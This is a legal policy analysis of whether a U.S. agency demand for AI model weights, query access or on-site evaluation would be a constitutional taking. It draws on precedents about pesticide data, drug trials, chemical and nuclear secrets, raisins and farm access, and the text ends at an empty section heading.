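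Under the system Congress adopted, the inventor of a new active ingredient first gets ten years of exclusive use, during which EPA may not use the inventor's studies to support anyone else's application without written permission. Under the current U.S. Code, the ten years run from the date EPA first registers the pesticide. The inventor can earn up to three more years by registering enough minor uses, such as treatments for small crops, according to the 2013 edition of the Code.

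A period of compensated reuse follows, ending fifteen years after the company submitted the data. During this period, EPA may rely on the studies without the owner's permission, but only if the later applicant has offered to pay. Suppose a company submitted its studies in 2000 and EPA registered the product in 2002. Without any extension, competitors would have needed permission until 2012 and would have had to offer payment until 2015. After that, they could have relied on the studies for free. For data that don't qualify for exclusive use, such as later studies of an old ingredient, the fifteen-year compensation period applies from the start.

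If the companies have not agreed on a price, or on a way to set one, within 90 days of the offer, either can demand binding arbitration. They share the arbitrators' fees equally. Courts can review the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. EPA registers the competitor's product without waiting for a price, so a dispute over money no longer keeps a pesticide off the market.

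Both companies have a strong reason to take part. A data owner that refuses to negotiate or arbitrate, or ignores the result, forfeits its right to payment, and a later applicant that does the same loses its registration. In its *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), EPA still tells applicants that it may deny or cancel a registration if they do not meet these requirements.

The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Appellant*, filed in *Monsanto* in February 1984, emphasized that the arrangement gives data owners something valuable. If Congress repealed FIFRA, the department argued, any competitor could copy an unpatented pesticide and sell it without running or citing a single test. Exclusive use and compensation therefore gave Monsanto more protection from competition than it would otherwise have had. The Court did not rest its decision on this argument, but the argument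 is a good one for test data, because much of the data's value comes from the requirement to test. It would work badly for closed weights, because even without regulation a competitor could not copy weights it had never seen.

Nobody pays the owner when EPA publishes its data. The current rules, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, instead protect the owner mainly by limiting who sees the data and what they can do with it. EPA may not knowingly give the data to a foreign or multinational business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, unless the owner consents. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they are not acting for such a business, and EPA must tell the owner who has received it. A domestic competitor might still obtain the studies, but it could not use them to register a product without following the rules on exclusive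 use and payment.

EPA must usually give the owner 30 days' notice before publishing details that normally stay secret, such as manufacturing processes, and the owner can go to court in the meantime. EPA may show protected information to its contractors if their work requires it, but the contractors must take security precautions. An official or contractor who willfully leaks it faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. These terms are far more detailed than those in either Senate bill that would give an agency access to weights.

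### Arbitration and what it has cost

Soon after *Monsanto*, thirteen large pesticide companies asked the Court to strike down the arbitration system. Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to judges with life tenure and protected salaries, and the companies argued that Congress could not send their disputes to private arbitrators with so little court review. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985), eight justices found that the system did not violate Article III. Justice Stevens agreed only that the companies should lose. According to ELR's case summary, *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agric. Prods. Co* (1985), he thought the companies lacked standing because winning would not have gotten them the relief they wanted.

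In the main opinion, O'Connor reasoned that FIFRA itself had created the right to payment from a later applicant, and that this right was part of a public program for controlling dangerous products. Congress could have charged later applicants a fee and used the money to subsidize the companies that produced the data. It could equally let the companies negotiate the price, with an arbitrator deciding if they failed to agree. Courts could still step in if an arbitrator committed misconduct or violated the Constitution. The Court left open whether Congress had given arbitrators too little guidance on how to calculate a price.

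The opinion also gives a second reason Monsanto lost on its later data. Under state law, a company gives up a trade secret when it reveals it to someone who has no duty to keep it. Companies that submitted data knowing the 1978 rules therefore kept no state property right in the data those rules let EPA reuse. Taken literally, this would let the government end a property right by announcing that it will not respect it, which is close to the argument the Court had rejected a year earlier. This reasoning makes more sense if the company had a real choice about whether to submit.

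One of the thirteen companies, Stauffer Chemical, had already been through arbitration. Its competitor PPG Industries had relied on Stauffer's data to register products containing butylate, and the two could not agree on a price. The proceedings lasted many months and filled 2,700 pages of transcript. In June 1983 the arbitrators awarded Stauffer $1,465,000, which was half its direct testing costs, plus a royalty of 15 cents, before adjustments, for every pound of butylate that PPG sold from 1983 to 1992. The royalty was meant to reflect the benefit PPG got from entering the market early and from using Stauffer's labels and instructions.

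Stauffer claimed the award was about $50 million too low, while PPG said it should have to pay only a share of what the tests had cost. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected PPG's argument because FIFRA does not prescribe any formula for compensation. Congress had removed the words "reasonable" and "for producing the test data" from the compensation clause in 1978. An EPA official had told a House subcommittee the year before, "We frankly don't know how to do it." The judge did not rule on PPG's separate allegation that Stauffer had misled the arbitrators.

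Arbitrators made a much larger award in a dispute over the insecticide malathion. Griffin, which started selling its malathion products in 1998, had registered them by citing 118 studies that belonged to Cheminova. After eleven days of hearings with sixteen witnesses, the arbitrators ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090, or about $112,000 a study, plus interest. They adjusted the cost of the studies for inflation and split it almost equally between the two companies. Griffin had asked to pay less because it had a smaller share of the market, but the arbitrators thought the opportunity to compete mattered more. Griffin then argued that courts had no power to enforce the award, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed and confirmed it in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002).

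Some disputes involve less money. Bergeson & Campbell's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award*, a law firm's note on a 2015 case, describes a $500,000 settlement that an industry task force and the Indian manufacturer Tagros negotiated during arbitration. Tagros then refused to sign it, so the arbitrator turned it into an award and a court confirmed it.

These sums are a poor guide to what a copy of a frontier model's weights would be worth. The arbitrators were mostly dividing the cost of tests that a competitor would otherwise have had to repeat, and that competitor was the obvious company to charge. If CAISI or the NSA evaluates a model for its own purposes, no competitor gets a registration as a result, so the government would be the natural payer. Reuse of test results may also be rare in AI. One set of toxicity studies can serve two companies that sell the same chemical,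 but two frontier models have different weights, so a test showing that one is safe is weak evidence about the other.

### What *Monsanto* left undecided

Monsanto's lawsuit did not challenge EPA's practice of having its own reviewers read a company's studies to decide that company's application, so the Supreme Court never had to rule on whether confidential access is a taking. Its reasoning favors the government, because it located the harm in what competitors gain, and they gain nothing when an official reads a secret and keeps it. A judge could easily extend that reasoning to evaluators who test an AI model in confidence, but the Court's decision does not require it.

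Monsanto submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, and could have kept those studies to itself by giving up American sales of that product. A developer covered by the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not always have that choice, because the duty can apply even to a model that it never releases. The government could not defend a demand for such a model as a voluntary exchange, as EPA defended its demand for Monsanto's data.

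Finally, EPA had asked for documents. A toxicity study can't be used as a pesticide, and even an official who had a pesticide's formula would need a factory to make it. The Justice Department relied on this distinction between data and product in its brief, arguing that the safety data were only one component of Monsanto's effort to develop a pesticide and that the company remained free to make and sell the pesticide itself. An AI developer that transferred its weights to an agency could also keep selling access to its model, but the agency would then hold a working copy of the product. The Court had no reason to consider whether that would make a difference.

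## How do drug, chemical and nuclear regulators obtain company secrets lawfully?

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court supported its idea of a voluntary exchange by citing two older cases, one about table syrup and one about nuclear power plants. Federal agencies had already been collecting company secrets for decades, and they still do. The programs for drugs, industrial chemicals and nuclear plants differ in what companies must submit, who sees it and what the companies get in return, so Congress has several examples to draw on in writing an AI law.

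### The syrup label

Corn Products Refining Company sold a syrup named Mary Jane, which was 85 percent corn syrup, 10 percent molasses and 5 percent sorghum. The label named these ingredients but left out the proportions. Kansas required syrup makers to print the percentages, and its board of health threatened to prosecute people who sold Mary Jane there without them. The company sued, arguing that its formula was secret and its ingredients harmless, so the rule took its property without due process of law.

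The Supreme Court held in *Corn Products Refining Company v. Eddy* (1919) that a manufacturer's right to keep its formulas and processes secret was subject to the state's power to require an honest description of the product. The Court considered it "too plain for argument" that nobody has a constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers fair information about them.

The Court gave this point about a paragraph and spent most of its opinion on whether Kansas had interfered with interstate commerce. It did not discuss compensation, because the company wanted to stop the rule, not to be paid for obeying it. Kansas had also asked only for the proportions of three ingredients, which is much less than full instructions for making the syrup.

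A law that required AI developers to tell customers how often a model fails a safety test would resemble the Kansas rule. A law that required developers to give an agency their models' weights would resemble it much less, because customers learn nothing about a model just because an agency has a copy, although the agency might later publish something useful.

### Drug trials and generic copies

Since 1938, drug companies have generally needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, an applicant must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's complete composition and a full description of how it makes the drug. It must also supply samples if the FDA asks.

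The main protection for these files is 21 U.S.C. 331(j). The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 331* forbids anyone to reveal a trade secret about a "method or process" that they learned through the approval system, or to use it to their own advantage. Officials in the FDA's parent department and courts hearing cases under the drug law may see the secret, and Congress can demand it. Private reviewers accredited by the FDA need the owner's written consent to disclose anything confidential. A Justice Department opinion on the provision explained that the manufacturer can waive the secrecy because it exists for the manufacturer's benefit.

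Congress could not simply copy this wording into an AI law, because weights are a product of training and a court might decide that they are neither a method nor a process. The provision also does little to control an agency's internal use of the information it holds, which was the issue in a dispute over a drug for chicks.

Schering Corporation made Garasol, an antibiotic for day-old chicks. The FDA approved it in 1978, and Schering's patent expired in 1980. A year later, Tri-Bio Laboratories asked the FDA to approve a copy with the same ingredients. It submitted no trials of its own and referred the FDA to Schering's. Tri-Bio sued after the FDA refused under its own 1971 regulation, which barred it from considering another company's information without that company's signed permission.

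In *Tri-Bio Laboratories, Inc. v. United States of America* (1987), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the FDA. Schering had submitted its data while the regulation was in force and could reasonably rely on it. Under *Monsanto*, the court reasoned, using the data for Tri-Bio's application would be a taking that the government would have to pay for. The court found nothing in the drug law to suggest that Congress had meant to pay for such use, so it read the law as forbidding it.

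The judges admitted that the result was odd, because the FDA had run its own tests during the lawsuit and found Tri-Bio's drug safe and effective. But the law did not let the agency approve a drug based on its own tests, and the judges worried that generic companies would otherwise file incomplete applications, sue and wait for the government to do the research. They acknowledged that repeating Schering's trials was wasteful and left the problem to Congress.

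In *Monsanto*, the promise that protected the company's data came from Congress. *Tri-Bio* extended that ruling to a promise made to Schering in an agency regulation, which could help AI developers. If the Commerce Department adopted a rule that evaluators would use a developer's weights only for testing, the developer could argue that breaking the rule was a taking. But other courts don't have to follow the Third Circuit, and an agency can usually change its rules for future submissions.

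For human drugs, a 1984 law lets a generic company rely on the original maker's trials if it shows that its copy delivers the same drug to the body in the same way. In return, the original maker gets a period of data exclusivity. Generic companies generally cannot apply until five years after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, or four years if they challenge a patent. New trials that support a change to an existing drug, such as a new use, can earn three years of exclusivity. The law also extends patents to make up for some of the time companies lose waiting for approval.

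Congress passed a similar law for animal drugs in 1988. In 2010 it set a longer period, twelve years, for biologics, which are complex medicines made from living cells. Before 2010, lawyers had debated whether the FDA could rely on the original makers' data, and Wasson's *Taking Biologics for Granted?* examined whether doing so would be a taking.

The exclusivity period compensates companies for the use of their trials, but it does not allow the FDA to pass their secrets to competitors. Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the government for a taking, alleging that the FDA had told generic companies how quickly Vanda's drugs dissolve, among other secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *Does Government Disclosure of a Company's Trade Secrets* (2024).

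### Chemical secrets that expire

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. The U.S. Code (2020) requires the notice to describe the chemical's molecular structure, its intended uses, how much the company expects to make and how many workers the chemical may affect. The company must also submit any health and environmental test results it already has. It does not normally have to run new tests, but EPA can order them. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the company has also had to wait for EPA to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk before starting production.

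Under TSCA's confidentiality rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*, EPA may release health and safety studies of any chemical that is on the market or that required a notice. It may not use this power to reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. The act also protects details of manufacturing processes, customers and sales indefinitely, without requiring companies to justify the secrecy in advance.

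To protect most other information, a company must claim confidentiality when submitting it, and state that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm and that others could not readily work out the secret by reverse engineering. It must then support the claim with evidence. EPA has 90 days to rule on the claims it reviews, which include most claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the rest. If EPA misses the deadline, the information stays protected.

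These claims expire after ten years unless the company shows that it still needs secrecy. Congress added this limit in the 2016 amendments, so the first claims reached the limit in June 2026. A company can request any number of ten-year extensions, but it must apply for each one at least 30 days before the claim expires. If it does not, EPA may publish the information without further warning, according to *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026).

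The system has been a lot of work for both EPA and companies. In April, EPA (2026) published a list of confidentiality claims due to expire by the end of July and said it would update it monthly. The law firm Steptoe's note *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) reported that several thousand submissions would be affected by the end of 2027 and that officials were "scrambling" to finish the online system for renewals. By June, EPA was also sending companies advance notices, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

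Expiry dates would suit some AI documents better than others. A description of a training method may be worthless to competitors after ten years, and probably much sooner. But a safety report that explains how to get a model to help with a biological weapon could still be dangerous then. Commercial secrecy rules are poorly suited to that danger, so Congress would need a separate rule for it.

EPA and environmental groups disagreed over what counts as a health and safety study, and the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the public should get the entire study document. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit let EPA leave out material that has no bearing on health or the environment, such as marketing plans and cost figures. An AI law could use the same approach to make public what evaluators found about a model's dangers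 while protecting the developer's product plans.

The chemical industry won another part of that case. EPA identifies some secret chemicals to the public only by a number, so a company that buys one may know the number but not the formula. Yet EPA's rule could end the manufacturer's protection if the buyer failed to claim secrecy when it filed its own report. The court struck down the rule to that extent. A similar problem could arise if an AI law required reports from cloud providers or from companies that build products on someone else's model. The law should not let those companies give up secrets that they don't own and may not know.

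EPA must share protected information with other federal officials who need it for health or environmental work, and with contractors who need it for their agency work. States can get it if they agree to keep it confidential, and doctors can get it to treat patients. EPA must also disclose a secret if it decides disclosure is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, even if that harms the company. It usually has to warn the owner 15 or 30 days before a disclosure to outsiders, which gives the owner time to sue. Anyone who knowingly leaks protected information faces up to a year in prison.

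These rules do not fully control what happens when someone sues the agency. In a case the Environmental Defense Fund brought in 2020, a judge ordered EPA to produce about 84 unredacted notices by March 23, 2026, with limits on who could see them and how they could be used. Arkema, a chemical company whose notices were among them, sued to stop the release. It argued that the order was too broad and protected its secrets too little, Steptoe reported. The court later extended EPA's deadline to May 22 while the parties tried to resolve Arkema's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026). An AI developer could face the same risk if a lawsuit challenged an agency's decision about the developer's model and the agency's records included the weights.

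TSCA gives the first manufacturer no exclusive period. Once a chemical is on the inventory, other companies can generally make it without filing a new notice. If EPA has ordered tests and one company has done them, EPA can excuse another company from repeating them, but the second company must pay a fair share of the cost. The first company's right to payment lasts at least five years. This arrangement resembles the pesticide scheme without the initial years of exclusive use.

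### Reactor designs and the right to withdraw them

Federal law on nuclear power originally favored sharing secrets with competitors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, license holders had to supply technical information so that the government could encourage as many others as possible to do similar work. From 1954, applicants still had to agree to supply the information that the government needed, but Congress allowed the government to use it only for national defense and security or to protect public health and safety. Industry also asked for compensation whenever the government's use of technical information hurt the company that had developed it, but Congress did not agree.

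Westinghouse, which built reactor equipment, regularly gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) technical details that were not public. In 1976, the NRC revised its rules on which documents the public could read. A company could ask it to withhold a trade secret, but the NRC could refuse if the public's right to understand a decision outweighed the company's competitive concerns. The company then had at least 30 days to withdraw the document. If it did, the NRC would return the document and take no formal account of it. However, the NRC would keep and publish information that had become the basis for a general safety rule.

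In *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1977), Westinghouse argued that the commission's rules authorized an uncompensated taking. The Third Circuit called this argument "fanciful" in most situations, because a company that submits information to get a valuable license does so voluntarily. The Supreme Court used very similar language about pesticide data seven years later.

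Westinghouse also objected that it had to choose between revealing its secrets and staying silent while the NRC wrote rules for its industry. The court replied that a right to be heard does not include a right to be heard in secret. Other companies and members of the public needed to see the evidence to challenge it.

The judges said a taking might occur if the government legally compelled an unwilling company to hand over a secret and then used it in a proceeding, since the submission would no longer be voluntary. They saw no immediate danger of this because the NRC could not enforce its own subpoenas. It had to ask a court, so the company could get a judge's decision before handing anything over. In a footnote, the judges suggested that the government might have to pay if a court did order disclosure.

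That situation came up a few years later, when General Electric gave the NRC an internal report in response to a subpoena. The NRC decided to publish the report and refused General Electric's request to withdraw it. In *General Elec. Co. v. NRC* (1984), the Seventh Circuit found no apparent violation of the freedom-of-information law or the NRC's own rules, but it sent the case back because the NRC had not properly explained its decision. A company that had not chosen to submit a document evidently had a less secure right to withdraw it.

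*Westinghouse* helps the government defend a demand for information from a developer that wants permission to release a model. It is much less helpful for defending a demand that can apply even without a release, like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The bill's daily fines would also put far more pressure on a developer than an NRC subpoena put on Westinghouse, since the fines could build up while the developer waited for a court to decide whether the demand was lawful. These differences make it harder to call the developer's compliance voluntary, though they don't make the demand a taking.

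### How the programs compare

| | Drugs | Industrial chemicals | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company submits** | Full trial reports, composition, manufacturing methods and samples on request | Chemical identity, uses, expected volumes and existing safety data; EPA can order more tests | Plant and equipment design, finances, environmental effects and market position |
| **Who may see it** | FDA and its parent department, courts in drug-law cases and Congress; trade-secret methods stay confidential | EPA, other officials and contractors who need it; the public can see most health and safety studies | NRC staff; the public too, unless the NRC agrees to withhold a secret or the owner withdraws it |
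| **Whether the agency may reuse it for competitors** | Yes for generic drugs, usually after three or five years; longer for biologics | Yes, to avoid repeating tests, but the competitor may have to share the cost | Not to help competitors enter the market, but it can become the basis for a general safety rule |
| **What the company gets** | Permission to sell, data exclusivity and possibly a longer patent | Permission to manufacture and, for some tests, a contribution from competitors | A license to build or operate |

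The NRC column describes the rules that the court reviewed in *Westinghouse*. The table also shows that companies do not always get money or exclusivity in return for their information; in the nuclear program, permission to operate was enough. Drug companies got more partly because Congress wanted to let competitors use their trials, which costs them sales, unlike a safety review by government staff.

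### Where AI differs

All three agencies collect information about products, but a model's weights are the product itself, and they are easy to copy. The FDA can ask for samples of a drug, but it can't copy a sample to make a thousand more. The drug and chemical laws rely heavily on punishing people who reveal secrets. Punishment may deter an official from leaking weights, but it wouldn't remove leaked copies from the internet. A court that accepted those laws' protections as a fair exchange for documents might therefore expect much stronger security for weights.

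The government also needs a copy of the model less than these programs might suggest. The FDA could not afford to repeat every company's trials, and the NRC has to study a plant's design because it cannot test the plant before it is built. But CAISI can test a finished model through queries or on-site access. This gives the developer a good practical argument against weight transfer, though *Monsanto* does not require the government to choose the least burdensome method. The argument would be stronger if a court applied a stricter test, because the government would then have to explain what it could learn only from its own copy, such as how the model handles classified material.

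AI also has no tradition of federal licensing. Drug companies have needed approval for new products since 1938, and commercial nuclear power grew out of a government program, so a company entering either industry knew it would have to disclose information to a regulator. The chemical industry is a better comparison for AI, because companies had been inventing and selling chemicals for generations before Congress required them to notify EPA. That history suggests Congress can begin regulating an established industry, though it leaves open how a new law could apply to models trained before it passed.

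Finally, competitors would rarely benefit from reusing an AI developer's test results. This gives developers one less reason to claim a taking, but it also deprives Congress of an inexpensive way to compensate them. Five years without generic competition is valuable to a drug company and costs the Treasury little directly. Because a promise not to let competitors rely on an AI developer's safety tests would be worth almost nothing, Congress would have to offer something else, such as permission to release the model or relief from state AI laws.

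## Is taking a copy of the weights a physical seizure or ordinary regulation?

A developer that sued over a demand for its weights would probably win if the court treated the demand as a physical appropriation, and lose if the court applied the Penn Central test. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, notes that commentators often describe takings cases this way but questions how firm the pattern is.

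### Raisins and strawberry plants

Under a 1937 law, a government committee could require California raisin growers to hand over part of their crop for free. It demanded 47 percent of the crop in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the next year. The committee owned these raisins and could sell them to exporters, give them away or dispose of them in other ways. Growers got a share of any profit left over, but for one of those years there was none.

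Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew raisins and also packed them for other growers, refused to set any aside. The government sent trucks to their plant, and the Hornes turned them away. The government then fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus just over $200,000 for disobeying the order.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government's demand for part of raisin growers' crops was a per se taking. A lower court had reasoned that the Takings Clause protects personal property (movable things such as crops and cars) less than it protects land. Eight of the nine justices rejected that distinction for physical appropriations. They also held that the growers' possible share of the profits could count toward compensation but could not prevent a taking. The Hornes, who had refused the demand, did not have to pay the resulting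 fines.

The Hornes accepted that the government could ban the sale of raisins without committing a per se taking. The government called their position strange, because a ban might have hurt them just as much. The Court answered that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends." Similarly, a court would treat an order keeping an AI model off the market as regulation but might treat taking a copy as a seizure, even though the order would usually cost the developer far more.

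Six years later, the Court applied the per se rule to property that the owners had kept. A California regulation let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower, complained that organizers had arrived without notice at 5 a.m. one day and disrupted work with bullhorns. It sued, as did Fowler Packing, which had blocked organizers from entering.

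The Court ruled for the growers by six votes to three in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). They still owned and farmed their land, but they had lost the right to keep union organizers off it, and the majority regarded that right as a fundamental part of ownership. The limited hours of access affected only how much compensation was due. The dissenters thought California had merely regulated the right to exclude, so the Penn Central test should apply.

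### How courts would judge a regulation

Until 1922, the Takings Clause covered only direct appropriations, and the Court set out the Penn Central factors for judging regulations in 1978. Under those factors, a regulation can cause owners large losses without being a taking. For example, the Court found no taking when the government banned the sale of eagle feathers, because owners did not have to surrender the feathers and could still keep them or give them away.

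For weights, the economic impact would depend on what the agency did with its copy. If the agency kept the copy on a secure government server for three months and then deleted it, the developer could go on selling access and might lose nothing measurable. The developer could lose a great deal if the agency let a competitor's engineers examine the model, as Warner's July bill might allow, or used the model for its own work and canceled its subscription. The developer could also argue that a second copy lowers the model's value even before any theft, because it makes theft more likely, but it would need evidence, such as a lower offer from an investor.

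The character of the government's action is the vaguest factor, and Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious." It concerns how closely the action resembles a classic seizure of property. A demand for weights seems harder to defend on this factor than a reporting rule, because the agency gets a working copy of the product. Strict limits on using the copy would help the government's case. The remaining factor, investment-backed expectations, depends largely on when the developer trained the model.

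A per se rule also covers regulation that leaves an owner with no economically beneficial use of the property. The Court announced it in *Lucas* (1992), a case about beachfront land, but added that owners of personal property should know that new rules might make their property worthless. According to inversecondemnation, a blog by takings lawyers, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to apply *Lucas* when drug companies claimed a taking of their trade secrets. The court classed trade secrets as intangible personal property and applied *Penn Central*, as the Supreme Court had in *Monsanto*. A developer that gave an agency a confidential copy would struggle under *Lucas* in any court, since it could still earn money from the model.

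### Why a copy might be a seizure

The government's most obvious defense is that the developer still has its weights. The growers in *Cedar Point* also kept their farms, but the Supreme Court still found a taking because they had to admit union organizers for three hours a day. A developer could argue that making it let an agency hold and run its model around the clock must therefore be a taking too.

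The right to exclude is also more important for a secret than for land. A farmer can still grow strawberries in a field that others may enter, but information has no value as a secret if anyone may see it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court called the right to exclude "central to the very definition" of a trade secret as property.

Bauermeister and Shapiro (2026), in *Brief of the Instituto de Libertad Económica para Puerto Rico*, argue more broadly that intangible property should be treated like any other. The Fifth Amendment protects "private property" and does not say that the property must be physical. Nineteenth-century governments paid when they took over intangible rights, such as the right to collect tolls. The brief also cites a case in which the government temporarily seized a laundry during wartime and had to compensate its owner for lost customers. Bauermeister and Shapiro were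 writing as advocates, but developers could use the same history. Developers could also point out that the majority in *Horne* relied partly on an old patent case to show that the Takings Clause protects more than land.

The method of delivery could matter more than it should. If a statute required the developer to hand over a disk, the government would be taking a physical object, and *Horne* would apply. The D.C. Circuit found a taking of printed books in *Valancourt Books* (2023), even though the publisher could print more. The disk might be worth only a few hundred dollars, so the developer would cite *Kimball Laundry* to claim the value of its contents. Congress could weaken the physical-taking argument by having the developer send the file over a network to a government-owned computer.

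### Why courts would probably call it regulation

The Hornes would have lost every right in the raisins they handed over, except a speculative share of the profits. A developer that sends a file to an agency can still run, sell, alter or delete its own copy. If the agency keeps the file confidential, competitors learn nothing, and under *Monsanto* the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors.

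Courts have also been reluctant to apply the rules for physical takings to intangible property. Hattingh knew of no company that had won a per se takings claim over trade secrets. He was writing about public disclosure, which destroys a secret without giving the government possession of anything. A copy held by an agency fits the traditional idea of a taking somewhat better than disclosure does.

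The closest comparison to copying the weights is probably a case about the baseball player Roberto Clemente. In 2021, Puerto Rico began charging drivers an extra $21 for new license plates with his name and image, and $5 for a matching registration tag. The program allegedly raised about $15 million for a government sports fund, while Clemente's family, which owned the trademark, received nothing. The family claimed a per se taking, but the First Circuit rejected the claim in January 2026 (inversecondemnation, 2026). According to Bauermeister and Shapiro, the judges reasoned that a physical intrusion ousts an owner in a way that trademark infringement does not.

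The Beacon Center of Tennessee (2026), which represented the family, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the per se rules exclude intangible property. On November 9, the Court declined to hear the case, according to its docket for *Clemente Properties, Inc. v. Pierluisi-Urrutia* (2026). The denial did not decide the question, so other appeals courts can still disagree with the First Circuit.

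A trademark is meant to be public, and the Clemente family could keep using the name while Puerto Rico used it. A developer with a secret, by contrast, wants to be the only one that has it, and a government copy ends that exclusivity. But Puerto Rico was selling someone else's brand and keeping the money, which looks much more like appropriation than running a safety test does. If a court won't apply the per se rule to the license plates, a developer will find it hard to win a case over a copy that the government uses only for testing.

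Judges would also worry that a per se rule for copies would cover too much. Governments routinely copy valuable private information through tax returns, subpoenas and license applications. If every such copy were a per se taking, EPA might owe a pesticide company money just for keeping its studies on file. A developer could reply that California raised a similar concern in *Cedar Point*, and the Court answered it by listing exceptions, including one for safety inspections tied to permits. Those exceptions might also limit a per se rule for weights.

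A lower court would probably apply the *Penn Central* test. The Supreme Court is harder to predict, since it extended the per se rule in both *Horne* and *Cedar Point* and has never decided whether copying a digital file can be a physical appropriation.

### Applying the rules to each kind of access

A demand for documents is the easiest to classify because it closely resembles the one in *Monsanto*. If an agency reads a safety report in confidence, the developer loses little and has no good argument that anyone has occupied or seized its property, so the government should win.

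Query access probably also counts as regulation. In *Cedar Point*, the Court distinguished an earlier case about a shopping center that had to let people hand out leaflets. The center already welcomed about 25,000 customers a day, so California had only limited how it treated people on its premises. A model on public sale is similar, because evaluators send it inputs just as customers do. An unreleased model, or a version with its safeguards switched off, is more like a farm closed to the public. But evaluators who query it from their own offices do not enter the developer's premises or take possession of the weights.

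The developer would have a better argument if an agency demanded enormous amounts of free computing. Evaluators would then tie up machines that the developer could have used to serve customers, which begins to look like taking over part of its equipment. Congress could avoid the problem by capping queries or paying for the computing time.

A developer would have a good argument that on-site access is a per se taking, even though it exposes the secret less than transferring the weights does. A statute that let government evaluators into a developer's offices would closely resemble the California regulation. Courts treat isolated trespasses as torts, not takings, but these visits would not count as isolated because the statute would create a continuing right to enter.

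The government would have a better defense if the visits were lawful searches. The Court said in *Cedar Point* that owners traditionally had no right to keep out an official conducting a reasonable search, so such a search takes nothing from them. Occasional inspections that satisfy the constitutional rules on searches would probably not be takings. Requiring a permanent desk for an examiner would be harder to defend, especially if the developer had not asked for permission to release anything. ARI's plan for continuous supervision could raise this problem. A developer that won might receive little compensation for a desk and some hours of access, and the government could avoid the dispute by having evaluators log in remotely.

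Weight transfer is the hardest to classify. If the agency may use its copy only for testing, must keep it confidential and delete it afterward, a court would probably apply the Penn Central test and rule for the government. The risk of a taking increases as the agency gets more control over the copy. An agency that could keep the weights indefinitely, use the model in place of products it would otherwise buy, and lend the copy to contractors would have many of an owner's powers. A court might call that an appropriation, or apply the Penn Central test and still find a taking because of the character of the government's action. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is vulnerable here because it specifies so little about what the Department of Energy may do with the weights.

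### Models trained before the law

The date of training matters mainly under the *Penn Central* test. If a demand for weights is a physical appropriation, the developer doesn't have to prove what it expected. The Court said in *Horne* that people do not expect the government to take their property, even if they expect it to regulate them.

A developer that trains a model after Congress passes an access law has a weak claim, because it knows before it spends the money that an agency may want a copy, much as Monsanto knew after 1978 how EPA could use its studies. The developer would still have a good argument if the agency broke limits Congress wrote into the law.

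A developer that trained its model before the law passed could argue that it invested when nothing required it to share the weights. The government would cite *Monsanto*, in which the Court looked to the rules in force when the company submitted its studies, so a law that Congress passed after the training but before the handover could still count as fair notice. But Monsanto could choose whether to submit those studies. Hattingh points out that a developer has no such choice when a law covers models already released, because it can no longer decide to stay out of the market. It might be able to withdraw an old model, but only by giving up the income from it.

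The government would respond that developers had years of warning. Musser lists several bills in Congress, starting with one in 2020 that would have required companies to keep detailed reports when their models made decisions about individuals. A 2021 bill would have ended trade secrecy privileges for algorithms in criminal cases, and a 2025 bill would have required impact assessments. These bills gave developers notice that disclosure rules might be coming, but much less reason to expect the government to demand a copy of a general-purpose model.

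Later developments were more directly relevant. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in August 2024, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 expressly mentioned weights. A developer therefore has a stronger claim for a model trained in 2021 than for one trained in 2024, and its claim is weakest for a model trained in 2026.

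A proposal is still not a law, and most bills never pass. If members of Congress could defeat an owner's expectations just by introducing a bill, they could weaken almost any property right.

The government could find some support in *Chang v. United States* (1988). American engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company because of an executive order, and the Federal Circuit denied their takings claim. Relations between the two countries were already so bad when the engineers signed that they could have foreseen such an order. Public warning signs can therefore count against a takings claim even before the government adopts a rule. By this reasoning, an AI developer would have difficulty claiming that it never expected testing. It could more plausibly claim that it never expected to lose sole possession of its weights, at least if it trained the model before September 2025.

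Less money will be at stake in this dispute as developers replace their older models. By the time a court decided the case, weights trained before the law might earn very little. They could still reveal methods the developer was using in newer models, so the claim would not always be worthless. Congress could avoid most of the problem by exempting models already on the market.

### Could the danger itself excuse payment?

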